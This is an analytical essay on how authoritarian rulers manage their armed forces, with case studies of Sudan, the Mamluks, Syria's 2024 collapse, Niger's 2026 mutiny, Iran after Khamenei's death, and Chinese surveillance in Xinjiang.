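Building up the RSF was a form of counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up armed forces outside the regular army to offset it. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied whether this protects rulers. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). For each force she noted who supervised it and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed, which let her identify the ones that could plausibly fight the army. She included rulers who fell, whereas much earlier research had looked mainly at those who survived.

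De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with other armed forces. Separate forces may find it harder to plot together because their officers seldom meet, or the counterbalancing force may fight back because its members expect the plotters to demote or disband them. She examined 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, and found much more evidence for the second explanation.

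Counterbalancing did not make coup attempts rarer, however, and an attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. Officers resent losing money and status to a rival force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that the risk rose after rulers created popular militias or intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. This pattern is at best a rough guide to individual cases. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana expanded a presidential guard, and his army overthrew him in 1966. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police, and both survived.

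A ruler therefore has to weigh a higher chance of a coup attempt against a lower chance that it succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attempt is 4 percent a year and half of attempts succeed, so his annual risk of losing power to a coup is 2 percent. If a new force raises the chance of an attempt to 6 percent but cuts the success rate to 30 percent, his risk falls only to 1.8 percent. If the chance of an attempt returns to 4 percent after the first year, his risk falls to 1.2 percent. So counterbalancing could be hardly worth the effort at first but worthwhile later, much as McGovern found for purges.

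De Bruin also found that a coup attempt is more likely to escalate into civil war where an armed counterweight exists, although most attempts do not escalate, with or without one. She contrasts the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the 1965 coup, which led to civil war. Soldiers who resist a coup to protect the ruler also create a second side in the fighting.

The result on attempts is the least secure of the three. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out the opposite explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup, which would have happened anyway. The economist Jerg Gutmann calls her book the most comprehensive account of the subject to date, though he would have liked more formal theory.

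Sudan fits her finding on civil war fairly well, if Matthews is right to call April 2023 a coup attempt, but it fits her finding on coup success badly. Bashir had more counterweights than most rulers and still fell in one night. She argues that counterweights resist a coup because they expect to lose from it, which suggests that Bashir fell because Hemedti did not expect to lose in April 2019. Hemedti had gold, Gulf patrons and his own troops, and Gosh's plotters only had to let him keep them. He came out of the coup as the second-ranking man in the state.

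### The sultan's slaves

Starting in the ninth century, Muslim rulers tried a more radical version of the same idea. They bought boys from outside the Islamic world, many of them Turks from the steppe, and trained them as soldiers. These mamluks had no family in the country, no land and no local allies, so everything they had came from their master.

The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought unusually large numbers of mamluks, or slave soldiers, in the 1240s, after other troops had deserted him and his mamluks had stayed. He died in 1249 while a crusader army was invading, and his mamluks did much to defeat it. His son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began giving the best posts to his own followers. The mamluks killed him in May 1250. They kept a child of his dynasty as nominal co-ruler for a few years, but their officers held power, so both the leader and the regime had changed.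 Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The mamluks were loyal to al-Salih while he was alive, as he had expected, but his son could not inherit that personal loyalty. After some years together, they also had a group of comrades with interests to protect, which they had lacked as boys.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long monarchs lasted in Western Europe and the Islamic world to see whether this way of raising armies had made rulers less secure in general. Tenures were similar in the eighth century. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a contested concept* summarizes their finding that Christian kings lasted increasingly longer than Muslim sultans over the following centuries, partly because the kings became less likely to be overthrown.

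Their explanation is that European kings had to raise soldiers through landowners, who had their own men and interests. These lords were strong enough to hold a king to his promises, so they had less need to remove him. A sultan with mamluks could ignore the local notables, who therefore never became strong enough to bargain with him. If that is right, the sultans made themselves less secure by no longer depending on people who might have constrained them. Boix and Svolik make a similar argument about dictators and their allies.

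The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the divergence itself. Western Europe and the Islamic world also differed in their rules of succession and their exposure to steppe invaders, and either could have affected how long rulers lasted. Historians disagree about what feudalism was, and some doubt that the word describes any single system. Causation may also run the other way, as in De Bruin's work, because a sultan who expected his relatives and notables to overthrow him had more reason to buy slaves. An earlier version, *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney 2011), says only that reliance on mamluks "may explain" why England had a Glorious Revolution and Egypt did not.

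### A protector with a commander of his own

Bashir and al-Salih both chose men who depended on them, but the dependence did not last. Bashir could have kept the RSF dependent by paying for it entirely himself, but after 2011 he did not have the money. Letting Hemedti earn his own income solved that problem but gave Hemedti the means to do without Bashir. This is the guardianship dilemma with a different guardian, and it would also arise with foreign troops or an AI-run force if somebody other than the ruler controlled them.

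Adding a protector does give a ruler some extra time, because a plotter has to win over one more commander. Bashir lasted nearly six years after he created the RSF, through a severe economic crisis. But the new commander can also refuse to defend the ruler when it matters, and he can use his own army to resist if others later try to disband it. Bashir avoided most of the consequences of that second problem because he had already been in custody for four years when the RSF and the regular army went to war in April 2023.

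Burhan may be repeating the arrangement. To fight the RSF, he has relied on former rebels from Darfur and on Islamist networks that supply the army with fighters and administrators. If he wins the war, he will have to decide whether to pay, absorb or disband these groups while they are still armed.

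## Syria 2024, an army that dissolved without a split at the top

Unlike the commanders who overthrew Omar al-Bashir, Bashar al-Assad's commanders in Syria still depended heavily on their president, and they stayed with him through 13 years of civil war. In late 2024, rebels with far fewer men than his army took the main cities and the capital in twelve days, even though no general had publicly broken with him beforehand.

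### Three armies in 2011

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Syria all needed their armies to save them, but only the Syrian army did. Ben Ali of Tunisia ruled mainly through the police and kept the army small and poor. In January 2011 soldiers deployed in the streets but did not put down the protests. According to early reports, the army chief, General Rachid Ammar, had refused an order to fire on the crowds, but there is little firm evidence that he received one. After Ben Ali fled, the army left the government to civilians.

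Egypt's army was much bigger and richer. It owned factories and land and received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. It sent tanks into Cairo on 28 January and announced three days later that it would not use force against the demonstrators. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February, and a council of generals took over. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, argues that the army eased him out to protect its own position and preserve the core of the regime.

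Protests began in Syria in March 2011, and the army fired on the protesters. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted over the next two years, most of them conscripts from the Sunni majority, and some officers left to organize armed resistance. Brigadier General Manaf Tlass of the Republican Guard, a friend of Assad's since childhood, fled in July 2012. But soldiers left alone or in small groups, and no division changed sides. *The Epochal Collapse* (Kabalan 2026) describes the military and security core as remarkably cohesive for more than a decade after the uprising began.

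### What tied Syrian officers to Assad

Assad's father, Hafez, took power in 1970 and filled the senior commands with fellow Alawites, members of a religious minority that makes up roughly a tenth of the population. Bashar's brother Maher commanded the Fourth Division, one of the best-equipped units, and other relatives held important security posts. An Alawite officer owed his career partly to the Assads and had reason to fear what a government drawn from the Sunni majority might do to his family. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Legacy of the Pillared Arab State*, the smaller and more vulnerable the group an Arab regime protected, the more determined the regime was to keep all its power.

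An officer who wanted to conspire had to evade several competing intelligence services that watched the army. Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, argues that these services dominated the army for decades and badly weakened it. During the war they forced soldiers to fight and shared out some of the money they extorted. Their control over the army went further than the counterbalancing in Sudan, where the army kept its own leadership and businesses.

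What officers had done for the Assad government also tied them to it. Government forces had killed many thousands of people while crushing a revolt in Hama in 1982. After 2011, a commander who had shelled a town or sent prisoners to be tortured could expect prison or death if the opposition won. With each year of war, more officers had done such things, so fewer could hope to serve another government.

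### Paine's model of disloyalty

Rulers are usually thought to fear their armies because of coups. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that a general who seizes power also takes on the ruler's enemies. If those enemies are strong, he could take power and then lose the war, so a grave threat may make him more loyal. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that a general can also be disloyal by abandoning the ruler to his enemies, hoping to keep a job under whoever replaces him.

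This example, which uses invented numbers and is much simpler than either model, compares a general's choices. Suppose ruling the country is worth 1 to him, his present post is worth 0.5, and prison or death is worth 0. A coup has a two-in-three chance of success and lowers his payoff by 0.1 whether it succeeds or fails. If he defends the ruler or replaces him, he must still defeat the opposition to keep his post or rule the country. If he stands aside, the opposition wins, and he gets 0.3 if the army is likely to survive the transition and 0.1 if it is not.

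| Chance of beating the opposition | Defend the ruler | Stage a coup | Stand aside, army likely to survive | Stand aside, army unlikely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When the opposition is weak, a coup is the general's best choice, with a payoff of 0.43 (two-thirds of 0.8, minus 0.1). When the two sides are evenly matched, loyalty beats a coup, as McMahon and Slantchev would expect. But a general whose army can survive the transition does better still by standing aside, while one whose army can't survive it keeps fighting. When the regime has a 10 percent chance of winning, both generals give up, and neither wants a coup because he would take over a war he would probably lose.

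Paine concludes that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. A ruler who expects his best troops to desert him has little reason to pay for them, even when he faces a serious revolt. In his model, a competent army will fight for the ruler only if the opposition is so radical that it threatens everyone in the elite.

For 2011, the model predicts that the Tunisian army would stand aside, because its officers had carried out little of Ben Ali's repression and any successor would need them. It also predicts disloyalty in Egypt, where the army had a great deal to preserve and good reason to think it could do so without Mubarak. Egypt's generals combined Paine's two options, first declining to defend Mubarak and then taking his place. Syria's officers could expect little from a new government, so the model predicts that they would fight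 as long as they had a fair chance of winning.

All three predictions are correct, but this is a weak test. We mostly infer the officers' expectations from their later actions, so a theory that fits the outcome will also appear to fit the expectations. "Competence" also describes the cases poorly, since Tunisia's army was small and badly equipped. The important difference was whether an army could outlive the ruler. Sayigh makes a similar distinction. He describes Egypt's armed forces as independent of the presidency and of any one section of society, whereas Assad's informal networks ran through the Syrian command, whose fortunes were tied to those of the Alawites.

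### Twelve days

In 2020 Russia and Turkey agreed to freeze the front lines in Syria, and Assad's army decayed afterwards. It had started the war with about half a million men, according to New Lines Magazine. By 2020 it had 130,000, many of them only on paper. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) draws on a dozen sources, including deserters, senior officers and Iraqi militia commanders, and on documents from an abandoned intelligence office. It reports that officers took bribes to let men go home, or sent them home and collected their pay. An Iraqi commander knew of a platoon that had only eight of its thirty soldiers.

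Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript, earned about 40 dollars a month and sometimes spent all of it on food. He manned an outpost near Idlib, the rebels' stronghold, with two other men instead of the usual eight, and his superiors did not trust one of the two with a gun. Reuters could not independently verify his story, but its other sources also described bribery and half-empty units.

On 27 November the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) attacked. Khouli's commanding officer phoned from a post behind the front and told him to stand and fight. Khouli put his phone on airplane mode, changed into civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and walked south. He looked back and saw others behind him. After the first man fled, he said, "everyone started to toss their weapons and run." Defections cascaded in the same way during the Philippine revolt, but among commanders rather than conscripts.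 A cascade among conscripts may start more easily, since a deserter doesn't need anyone to agree on who should rule next.

The high command ordered full combat readiness on 28 November. Aleppo, Syria's second city, fell the next day without a major battle. Security sources told Reuters that units there received no clear plan and had to improvise or fall back toward Homs. In early December one of the intelligence services accused its own men of "laxity" and threatened to punish anyone who did not fight. The government also raised military pay by 50 percent and called for volunteers. Muhsen AlMustafa, a researcher quoted in Enab Baladi's *11 days end 53 years*, considered both measures little more than psychological support for an army already collapsing.

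Assad's allies had rescued him before, but most of them had gone. Iranian advisers and allied militias had run much of the army's operational command. Many of the advisers left after an air strike on 1 April killed senior Iranian commanders in Damascus. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had provided the operational command in Aleppo, withdrew most of its men in October to fight Israel. Russian jets still bombed the rebels as they advanced, but there was no effective ground force to exploit the strikes. Assad flew to Moscow on 28 November to ask for more military help. Iran International's *Assad sought Russia’s military backing, skipped Iran* relays a Reuters report that Moscow turned him down, and that he did not ask Iran for troops because he feared Israeli retaliation.

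Hama fell on 5 December. Two days later, Assad told about 30 army and security chiefs at the Defense Ministry that Russian help was on its way and urged them to hold out, according to a commander who spoke to Reuters. Hours later he left for the airport. Nakhoul, Gebeily and colleagues (2024) report in *Assad's final hours in Syria* that he did not tell his brother, Maher al-Assad, or his cousins about his plans. A former aide told AFP (2024) that Maher learned of the departure by chance while he was with his soldiers defending Damascus, and left by helicopter.

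Assad gave a different account in a statement reported by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). He said he had not planned to leave, had stayed in Damascus until the morning of 8 December, and had then gone to a Russian base to oversee the fighting. He had an obvious reason to deny running away, as his former aides did to blame him, but neither side said that a general forced him out.

The officers were right to doubt the army's future. Within days, HTS leader Ahmad al-Sharaa said he would dissolve Assad's security forces. Khaddour's *An Army of “Sons of the Regions”* (2026) describes the armed forces that followed as an emergency reorganization to stop the country from fragmenting, with a loose structure that may yet encourage it to do so.

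### Whether Syria counts against the thesis

Syria appears to be a counterexample to the thesis that elite splits trigger authoritarian breakdown. The regime broke down completely, yet no member of the ruling coalition is known to have resigned in protest, published an open letter or approached the opposition in the year before the offensive. The security chiefs were still attending Assad's briefings on the regime's last full day. If anything, Assad deserted the coalition. The rebels were much weaker on paper and the army hardly fought, so it is hard to defend the thesis by calling the collapse an ordinary military defeat that needs no split to explain it.

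The collapse can also be read as a defection by the rank and file. Khouli disobeyed a direct order, as did thousands of others. Assad could have replaced any one of them, but not most of his infantry in a week. The collapse therefore supports the general idea that rulers fall when people stop obeying them, but not the claim about elites, because a conscript paid 40 dollars a month doesn't belong to the ruling coalition. Counting him as an insider would again make the thesis true by definition.

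A third possibility is that the senior commanders had secretly split from Assad. Sayigh thinks pay and desertion do not fully explain why the high command abandoned its early attempts to form new defensive lines and became completely passive. He thinks the dozens of senior officers in Damascus on the last day may well have told Assad that they would not fight for him. A serving intelligence officer told Reuters that resentment had grown over the previous year, even among high-ranking Alawites. In EMEA Tribune's *The implosion of Assad’s army*, soldiers accuse their generals of betrayal and describe radio silence from their superiors and unfamiliar voices giving orders.

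The evidence falls well short of showing that the generals agreed before 27 November to let Assad fall, which would have been an elite split in the full sense. Radio silence would also be expected from an army whose foreign officers had left and whose command center barely worked. If the commanders told Assad on 7 December that they would not fight, they did so after losing Aleppo and Hama, so their refusal was an effect of the collapse. By then, their chance of winning had fallen to that in the bottom row of the invented example.

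Syria therefore counts against the thesis for now. The regime's enemies now hold its files, so better evidence of what the generals were planning could still appear.

### Niger, where frontline soldiers lost

Soldiers in Niger also turned on a military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, in August 2026, but they attacked the capital instead of going home. Tchiani led the presidential guard until July 2023, when he overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and blamed him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes how security has deteriorated since. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over living conditions and supplies, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

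In the early hours of 29 August 2026, soldiers seized Air Base 101, next to the airport in Niamey, and attacked the presidential palace and state television. State media described them as "hundreds of disaffected soldiers," according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Many came from special forces units that had been fighting jihadists in the southwest, according to Bénin Web TV's *Niger : une mutinerie de militaires matée à Niamey* (2026). ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reports that the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard deployed against them, but the guard held the palace. The mutineers held the base for hours, until Africa Corps, a Russian military force with 200 to 300 men in Niger, joined the fighting on the government's side. Loyalist forces retook the base by early evening, and both the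 leader and the regime survived.

The mutineers' aims are unclear. They took state television off the air for a little over an hour, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026), and seizing a broadcaster is typical of a coup. But they made no public demands, and Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) cautions that the public evidence does not yet establish an organized plan to take power. State television blamed France, which has always denied such accusations.

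The soldiers' grievances are better documented. An attack in August had killed 18 of their comrades, and they sometimes lacked air support and suitable equipment. The day after the mutiny, the government held a ceremony for three presidential guards who had died in it. An observer cited in Bénin Web TV's *Niger : après la mutinerie à Niamey, les raisons de la colère* (2026) pointed out that soldiers killed at the front do not receive the same honors. According to an October analysis from allAfrica (2026), Niger has two armies, the presidential guard and everyone else, and the guard gets the best equipment and the safest postings.

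Assad's soldiers had similar complaints about neglect, but a rebel army was advancing as they left their posts, so desertion was enough to bring down the government. In Niger, the jihadists were not about to capture Niamey, so soldiers could threaten Tchiani only by defeating the men around him.

### What a foreign patron buys and what it costs

The Russians in Niamey defended Tchiani when he could not count on most of his own army. Foreign troops have no relatives among the mutineers and little hope of governing the country themselves, so they can defend a ruler without posing much of a coup threat. By contrast, a former soldier in Assad's army told Reuters that he had cousins among the rebels and cheered when they advanced. A patron can also act quickly. The mutineers were trying to win support from units outside Niamey, and losing the base on the first day gave those units a good reason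 to stay out. The Russians may deserve less credit than they have claimed, since the researcher Alex Thurston says Algeria's air force also helped.

A ruler who relies on this protection depends on decisions made in another capital. Russia was fighting in Ukraine in 2024, and Iran and Hezbollah had suffered heavy losses against Israel. Assad controlled none of this. On 7 December Moscow called for a political transition. It then arranged Assad's escape, though it had given up on his government.

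Scholars disagree about how much this explains. Kabalan argues that changes outside Syria often decide civil wars in countries like it, and he counts five regional and international crises that converged in Assad's last five years in power. *The reasons behind the different outcomes of power struggle in Syria* (Niakooee and Mousavi Kordmiri, 2025) gives more weight to domestic causes, including Assad's declining support among minorities and the erosion of the army. Belhadj Klaz attributes desertion and corruption to decades of damage by the intelligence services. But by his own account, the army already needed Hezbollah and Iranian officers to coordinate its operations between 2014 and 2017. A weakness that old cannot by itself explain why the regime fell in 2024 and not in 2015, when it was also losing ground. The loss of Assad's allies explains the timing better, although Russian air power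 could still have helped him if his infantry had been willing to fight.

The two causes are also connected. Assad could survive for years without repairing his own command because Hezbollah and Iranian officers ran the important operations. The foreign militias despised his regular troops and often refused to fight beside them. When the foreign forces left, he had few commanders able to take over.

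Tchiani may be starting down the same path. On 11 September he replaced the army's chief of staff, but a new chief does not get front-line units more ammunition, and Tchiani cannot dismiss whole battalions that are holding off the jihadists. Analysts cited by Bénin Web TV fear more unrest and say some of the army resents the Russians for firing on Nigerien soldiers. The Russians protecting Tchiani can also be defeated. In April 2026 jihadists and Tuareg separatists drove Russian forces out of Kidal in neighboring Mali, and Mali's defense minister was among the dead.

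The mutineers in August attacked Base 101, where the Africa Corps has its headquarters, so Russia may not defend Tchiani in a crisis that doesn't threaten its own forces.

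## Iran 2026, the ruling coalition after the killing of its leader

An American and Israeli air attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after the security forces had shot thousands of protesters. The bombing also killed much of the senior leadership. Bashar al-Assad's regime had ended within hours of his flight to Moscow, but the Islamic Republic still governed Iran at the end of November. Although its new leaders quarreled in public over the war, no senior commander is known to have turned against the regime.

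### From the protests to the succession

The protests began in late December 2025 over rising prices and the collapse of the currency. *How is the Iranian regime still standing?* (Ali 2026) describes how they quickly became a broader challenge to clerical rule. The worst killing came on 8 and 9 January, and the highest estimate of the dead is more than ten times the lowest. The government acknowledged 3,117 deaths. HRANA, a US-based human rights group that tries to confirm each death, had counted about 7,000 by February. NUS Middle East Institute's *As Iran Teeters, Factionalism, Instability, and Extremism Loom* mentions observers who believe that 10,000 or more died.

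The highest estimate of deaths, over 36,500, comes from Iran International, a London-based broadcaster opposed to the government. It rests on confidential documents that the broadcaster says it reviewed, so outsiders cannot check it. Counts of confirmed deaths are probably too low, since families were afraid to talk and the government had cut off the internet. Whichever independent estimate is right, many men obeyed orders to shoot.

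Khamenei had led Iran for some 37 years. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose the supreme leader, named his son Mojtaba, who was 56 and had never held a government post. In *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, Azarmehr (2026) relays the official account that 59 members attended and 49 voted for him, but doubts it. The bombing could explain the 29 absences as easily as reluctance could. Iran International reported that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), the force the revolution's leaders set up in 1979 to defend it, had pushed for a quick choice outside the normal legal procedure. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) repeats reports that figures in the Guards threatened members of the assembly and were later promoted.

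The strikes reportedly wounded Mojtaba too, and he has communicated only in writing. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) point out in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he did not send even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies in July. The men governing in his name had agreed to a ceasefire with the United States in June, but it collapsed in July, when the Guards attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and the Americans retaliated.

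In August, decrees in Mojtaba's name confirmed Ahmad Vahidi as head of the Guards and put Mohsen Rezaei, who led the Guards until 1997, in charge of the national security council. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* reports that another written message was released on 26 November, but that Mojtaba had still not appeared in public.

### What held the insiders together

Like Sudan's Rapid Support Forces under Omar al-Bashir, the Guards are a counterweight to the regular army and have their own income. Gold revenue helped the Rapid Support Forces' commander, Hemedti, abandon Bashir, but the Guards' wealth seems to have tied them to the regime. This is plausibly because much of their income depends on state contracts and trade that evades sanctions, which a new government might end.

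A proposal published shortly before the war showed Guards commanders what a reformed state might do to them. The moderate newspaper Jomhouri-e Eslami called for merging the Guards into the regular army and criticized their role in the economy, politics and the media. Sinaiee (2026), in *Talk of dissolving IRGC revives debate over Iran's dual military*, reports that the hardline paper Kayhan called the proposal "a project to eliminate the IRGC." Civilians also had privileges to protect. Stimson Center's *Iran's Uncertain Transition* describes businessmen and officials who can block any agreement with foreign powers that threatens their privileges.

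Commanders who had taken part in the January killings could also expect prison or revenge under a new government, as Assad's officers could. The United States and the European Union both list the Guards as a terrorist organization, which makes exile in the West unattractive. These risks may keep commanders loyal, but this is inferred from their situation, because few officers would admit that they stay loyal to avoid a trial.

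FPRI's *Humiliation and Transformation* (2025) names ideology alongside patronage and appointments based on loyalty, but belief is harder to assess. An officer promoted for loyalty for twenty years may be a sincere believer, or may have learned to talk like one. Clerics had a more obvious stake, since offices such as a seat in the Assembly of Experts exist only in a clerical state. But they have been losing influence to the Guards, and a commentator quoted by DW calls Mojtaba the "ideological cover" for military rule.

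The Guards had prepared for the loss of their headquarters. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded them from 2007 to 2019, set up provincial commands to deal with foreign invasion and domestic unrest. In Middle East Forum's *A Shadowy New Hardline Alliance Is Reshaping Iran's Regime from Within*, Iran specialists Saeid Golkar and Kasra Aarabi credit him with the decentralized strategy the Guards used in the war. Izadi (2026) writes in *The War with Iran Made the IRGC Stronger* that the Guards could still fight in April despite losing many senior leaders. Decentralization explains how local commanders could carry on without Tehran, but not why they wanted to, since their independence would also have let them refuse.

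The war made compromise look like treason. Keath and Rising (2026) report in *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* that hard-liners held nightly rallies in Tehran and other cities during the war, which intimidated possible dissenters. In *Iran*, Taheri (2026) cites a regime ideologue who claimed that the war had halted the momentum of the uprising, which might resume if the fighting suddenly stopped. This is weak evidence from a single opinion column, but it shows why some insiders might have preferred the war to continue.

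### Refusals, absences and rumors

There is little solid evidence of disobedience in the security forces. Iran International reported disruption in the chain of command, criticism of senior commanders by their subordinates, troops missing from their bases and diplomats seeking asylum, but its article names no unit and gives no numbers. The missing troops have not necessarily deserted, since commanders may disperse troops to protect them from air strikes.

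Other claims are closer to rumor. Hilotin's *Who's in charge?* repeats reports of purges, loyalty tests and rivalry between branches of the Guards. An opinion column in Philenews, a Cypriot outlet, claims that some Guards units were paid late or only in part. Poor pay was one reason soldiers left Assad's army, so that claim would be important if confirmed.

The better-documented refusals came from the Guards, against Iran's own diplomats. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had tentatively agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the Guards overruled him, according to Open Magazine's *Inside Iran's Power Struggle*, which relies on the Institute for the Study of War. In July, their attacks on shipping wrecked the ceasefire he had helped negotiate. The Guards were using their power to refuse, but this is hard to call a defection because nobody outside the inner circle knows what the supreme leader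 had ordered.

### Whether the coalition is fracturing

At Khamenei's funeral, mourners chanted "death to the compromiser" at President Masoud Pezeshkian, and a mob threw rocks at Araghchi. *Iran's hardliners warn of a 'coup' as US truce comes under pressure* (Salem 2026) reports that hard-liners accused both men and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, of plotting a coup against the unseen leader. Mahmoud Nabavian, a lawmaker among the accusers, lost his place on parliament's national security committee. RFE/RL's *Is The Deal With Washington Fracturing Iran's Elite Consensus?* cites an unauthorized statement by senior clerics and a censored prime-time broadcast as evidence of unprecedented fractures.

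The elite split openly, but both sides wanted the Islamic Republic to survive. Al Majalla's *The war inside Iran's right* describes two hardline camps that despise each other and differ more over lineage and patronage than over policy. Neither is known to have approached the people who had protested in January, a step that would have crossed Przeworski's first threshold. The crowds that the hard-liners mobilized were the regime's own supporters.

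Golkar and Aarabi place the rivalry inside the Guards. They think Vahidi and Jafari have allied against Ghalibaf, who is also a veteran of the Guards. Vahidi had spent years in government posts and needed a following among younger Guardsmen, which Jafari could provide. The alliance is best treated as a plausible report, because Golkar and Aarabi rely partly on private information and both work with United Against Nuclear Iran, an American group that campaigns for pressure on Tehran.

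Golkar (2026), in *Why the IRGC Is the War's Biggest Winner*, argues that the war completed the Revolutionary Guards' long rise from a militia to something close to the state. He concludes that Iran's future depends on whether the Guards stay cohesive, so he does not expect the feuds to weaken their grip on the country unless the Guards themselves divide.

Events up to late November mostly favor the view that the coalition held. Rezaei had been Vahidi's commander for many years. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted by Keath and Rising, took the August appointments as a sign of "internal cohesion." The hard-liners had threatened President Pezeshkian but did not drive him out. On 9 November he said that Mojtaba had told officials to negotiate an end to the state of "neither war nor peace" with the United States, according to Outlook India's *Who Runs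 Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*. Pezeshkian could still claim the leader's authority for the policy that hard-liners called a betrayal.

The return of Hossein Taeb as head of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer street force, is better evidence that the leadership felt insecure. He led the Basij during the 2009 crackdown on protests, so his return suggests that the leadership expected more unrest. In Raufoglu's *The Islamic Republic Is Weaker Than It Wants The World To Believe*, the researcher Zineb Riboua argues that growing repression reflects weakness. This is hard to test because secure dictators also repress people. The economy is a more concrete danger to the coalition. DW cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that output would shrink by about 6 percent in 2026, with inflation of 68.9 percent, which would leave less money to reward supporters.

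### Protest without defection

The January protests fit the claim that mass protest fails when no part of the security forces defects. The protests spread across the country, security forces opened fire, no unit is known to have changed sides, and the regime stayed in power. One more failure doesn't prove the claim, which a single successful protest without defections would refute. It is also unclear whether the protests failed because soldiers stayed loyal or soldiers stayed loyal because they expected the protests to fail. Soldiers' expectations of who would win also shaped their choices in the Philippine cascade.

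More time might also have changed the outcome. The Shah's troops fired on a crowd in Tehran in September 1978, and his army did not declare itself neutral until the following February. In 2026 only seven weeks passed between the massacre and the first air strikes. If some officers were beginning to doubt their orders, the war interrupted that process before anyone could see whether it would lead to defections.

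### A coalition without its leader

Khamenei's death is unusually good evidence for the claim that a regime is its coalition, not its leader. When insiders overthrow a ruler, his fall is itself a sign that the coalition has weakened, so it is hard to tell what his absence alone would have done. Foreigners, not insiders, killed Khamenei, though they may have chosen the moment because his regime looked weak. Insiders filled his post in eight days and governed for almost nine months under a man the public never saw, so they evidently did not need Ali Khamenei in particular.

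The ruling coalition may still have needed a supreme leader. The constitution allows a council of three to stand in for a leader who cannot do his job, but no one has announced invoking this provision for Mojtaba. Politicians on both sides of the quarrel claimed to be carrying out his wishes, and accusations of a coup spread partly because hard-liners had no access to him and could not ask him. While he stayed out of sight, Mojtaba could lend his name to decisions, but he could not easily settle disputes in public as his father had.

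Iran is also a favorable case for the claim because it had a written succession procedure, had already used it when the republic's founder died in 1989, and had plenty of experienced commanders to promote. Personalist dictatorships often lack all three.

Whether the same regime survived is debatable, because Geddes and colleagues count unwritten rules as part of a regime. If the Guards forced the clerics to pick Mojtaba, those rules had moved far toward military rule while the constitution stayed the same. But Golkar describes a transformation that took decades, so the change may not date from February 2026.

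The foreign attack makes both tests harder to interpret because it had opposing effects that we can't observe separately. It killed commanders and cut revenue, which should have weakened the coalition, but it also gave insiders a common enemy and made a coup less attractive, since whoever took over would inherit the war. The attack also came from the air. Unlike in Syria, no rebel army was approaching the capital, so even widespread desertion would not have let a rival force take Tehran.

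Keath and Rising found no sign of new protests by late August, even as Iranians struggled to afford basic goods. People may have been afraid of another massacre or preoccupied with the war. Iran International suggests that they were waiting for the security forces to look weaker. Those forces have not faced a crowd as large as January's since their commanders died, so it is unclear whether they would fire on one again.

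## China, surveillance technology and the purge of the generals

Iran's leaders survived the protests of January 2026 because many armed men obeyed orders to shoot. China's leaders have spent heavily on cameras, databases and automated censorship to stop protests long before such orders are needed, so China is a good test of how far digital tools can replace regime insiders. Xi Jinping has also carried out the country's biggest military purge in half a century, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026).

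### What the state has automated

One of the best-documented policing systems is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the western region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares it with five AI systems used in other countries, drawing on procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative reports. The platform combines biometric, medical, utility, location and phone data with records from second-hand car databases. Some of the cameras that feed it run software meant to pick out Uyghur faces.

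The platform collects data in sophisticated ways but uses it crudely. Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined whom to detain. Officials also enter reports by hand, for example that a resident has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. The security services disclose little about the platform, so its current version may work differently.

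An older leak gives a sense of how much work the platform left to people. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published an internal bulletin covering one week of June 2017 in southern Xinjiang. The platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training," meaning the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. Police had to find the people on the list, and guards had to hold them.

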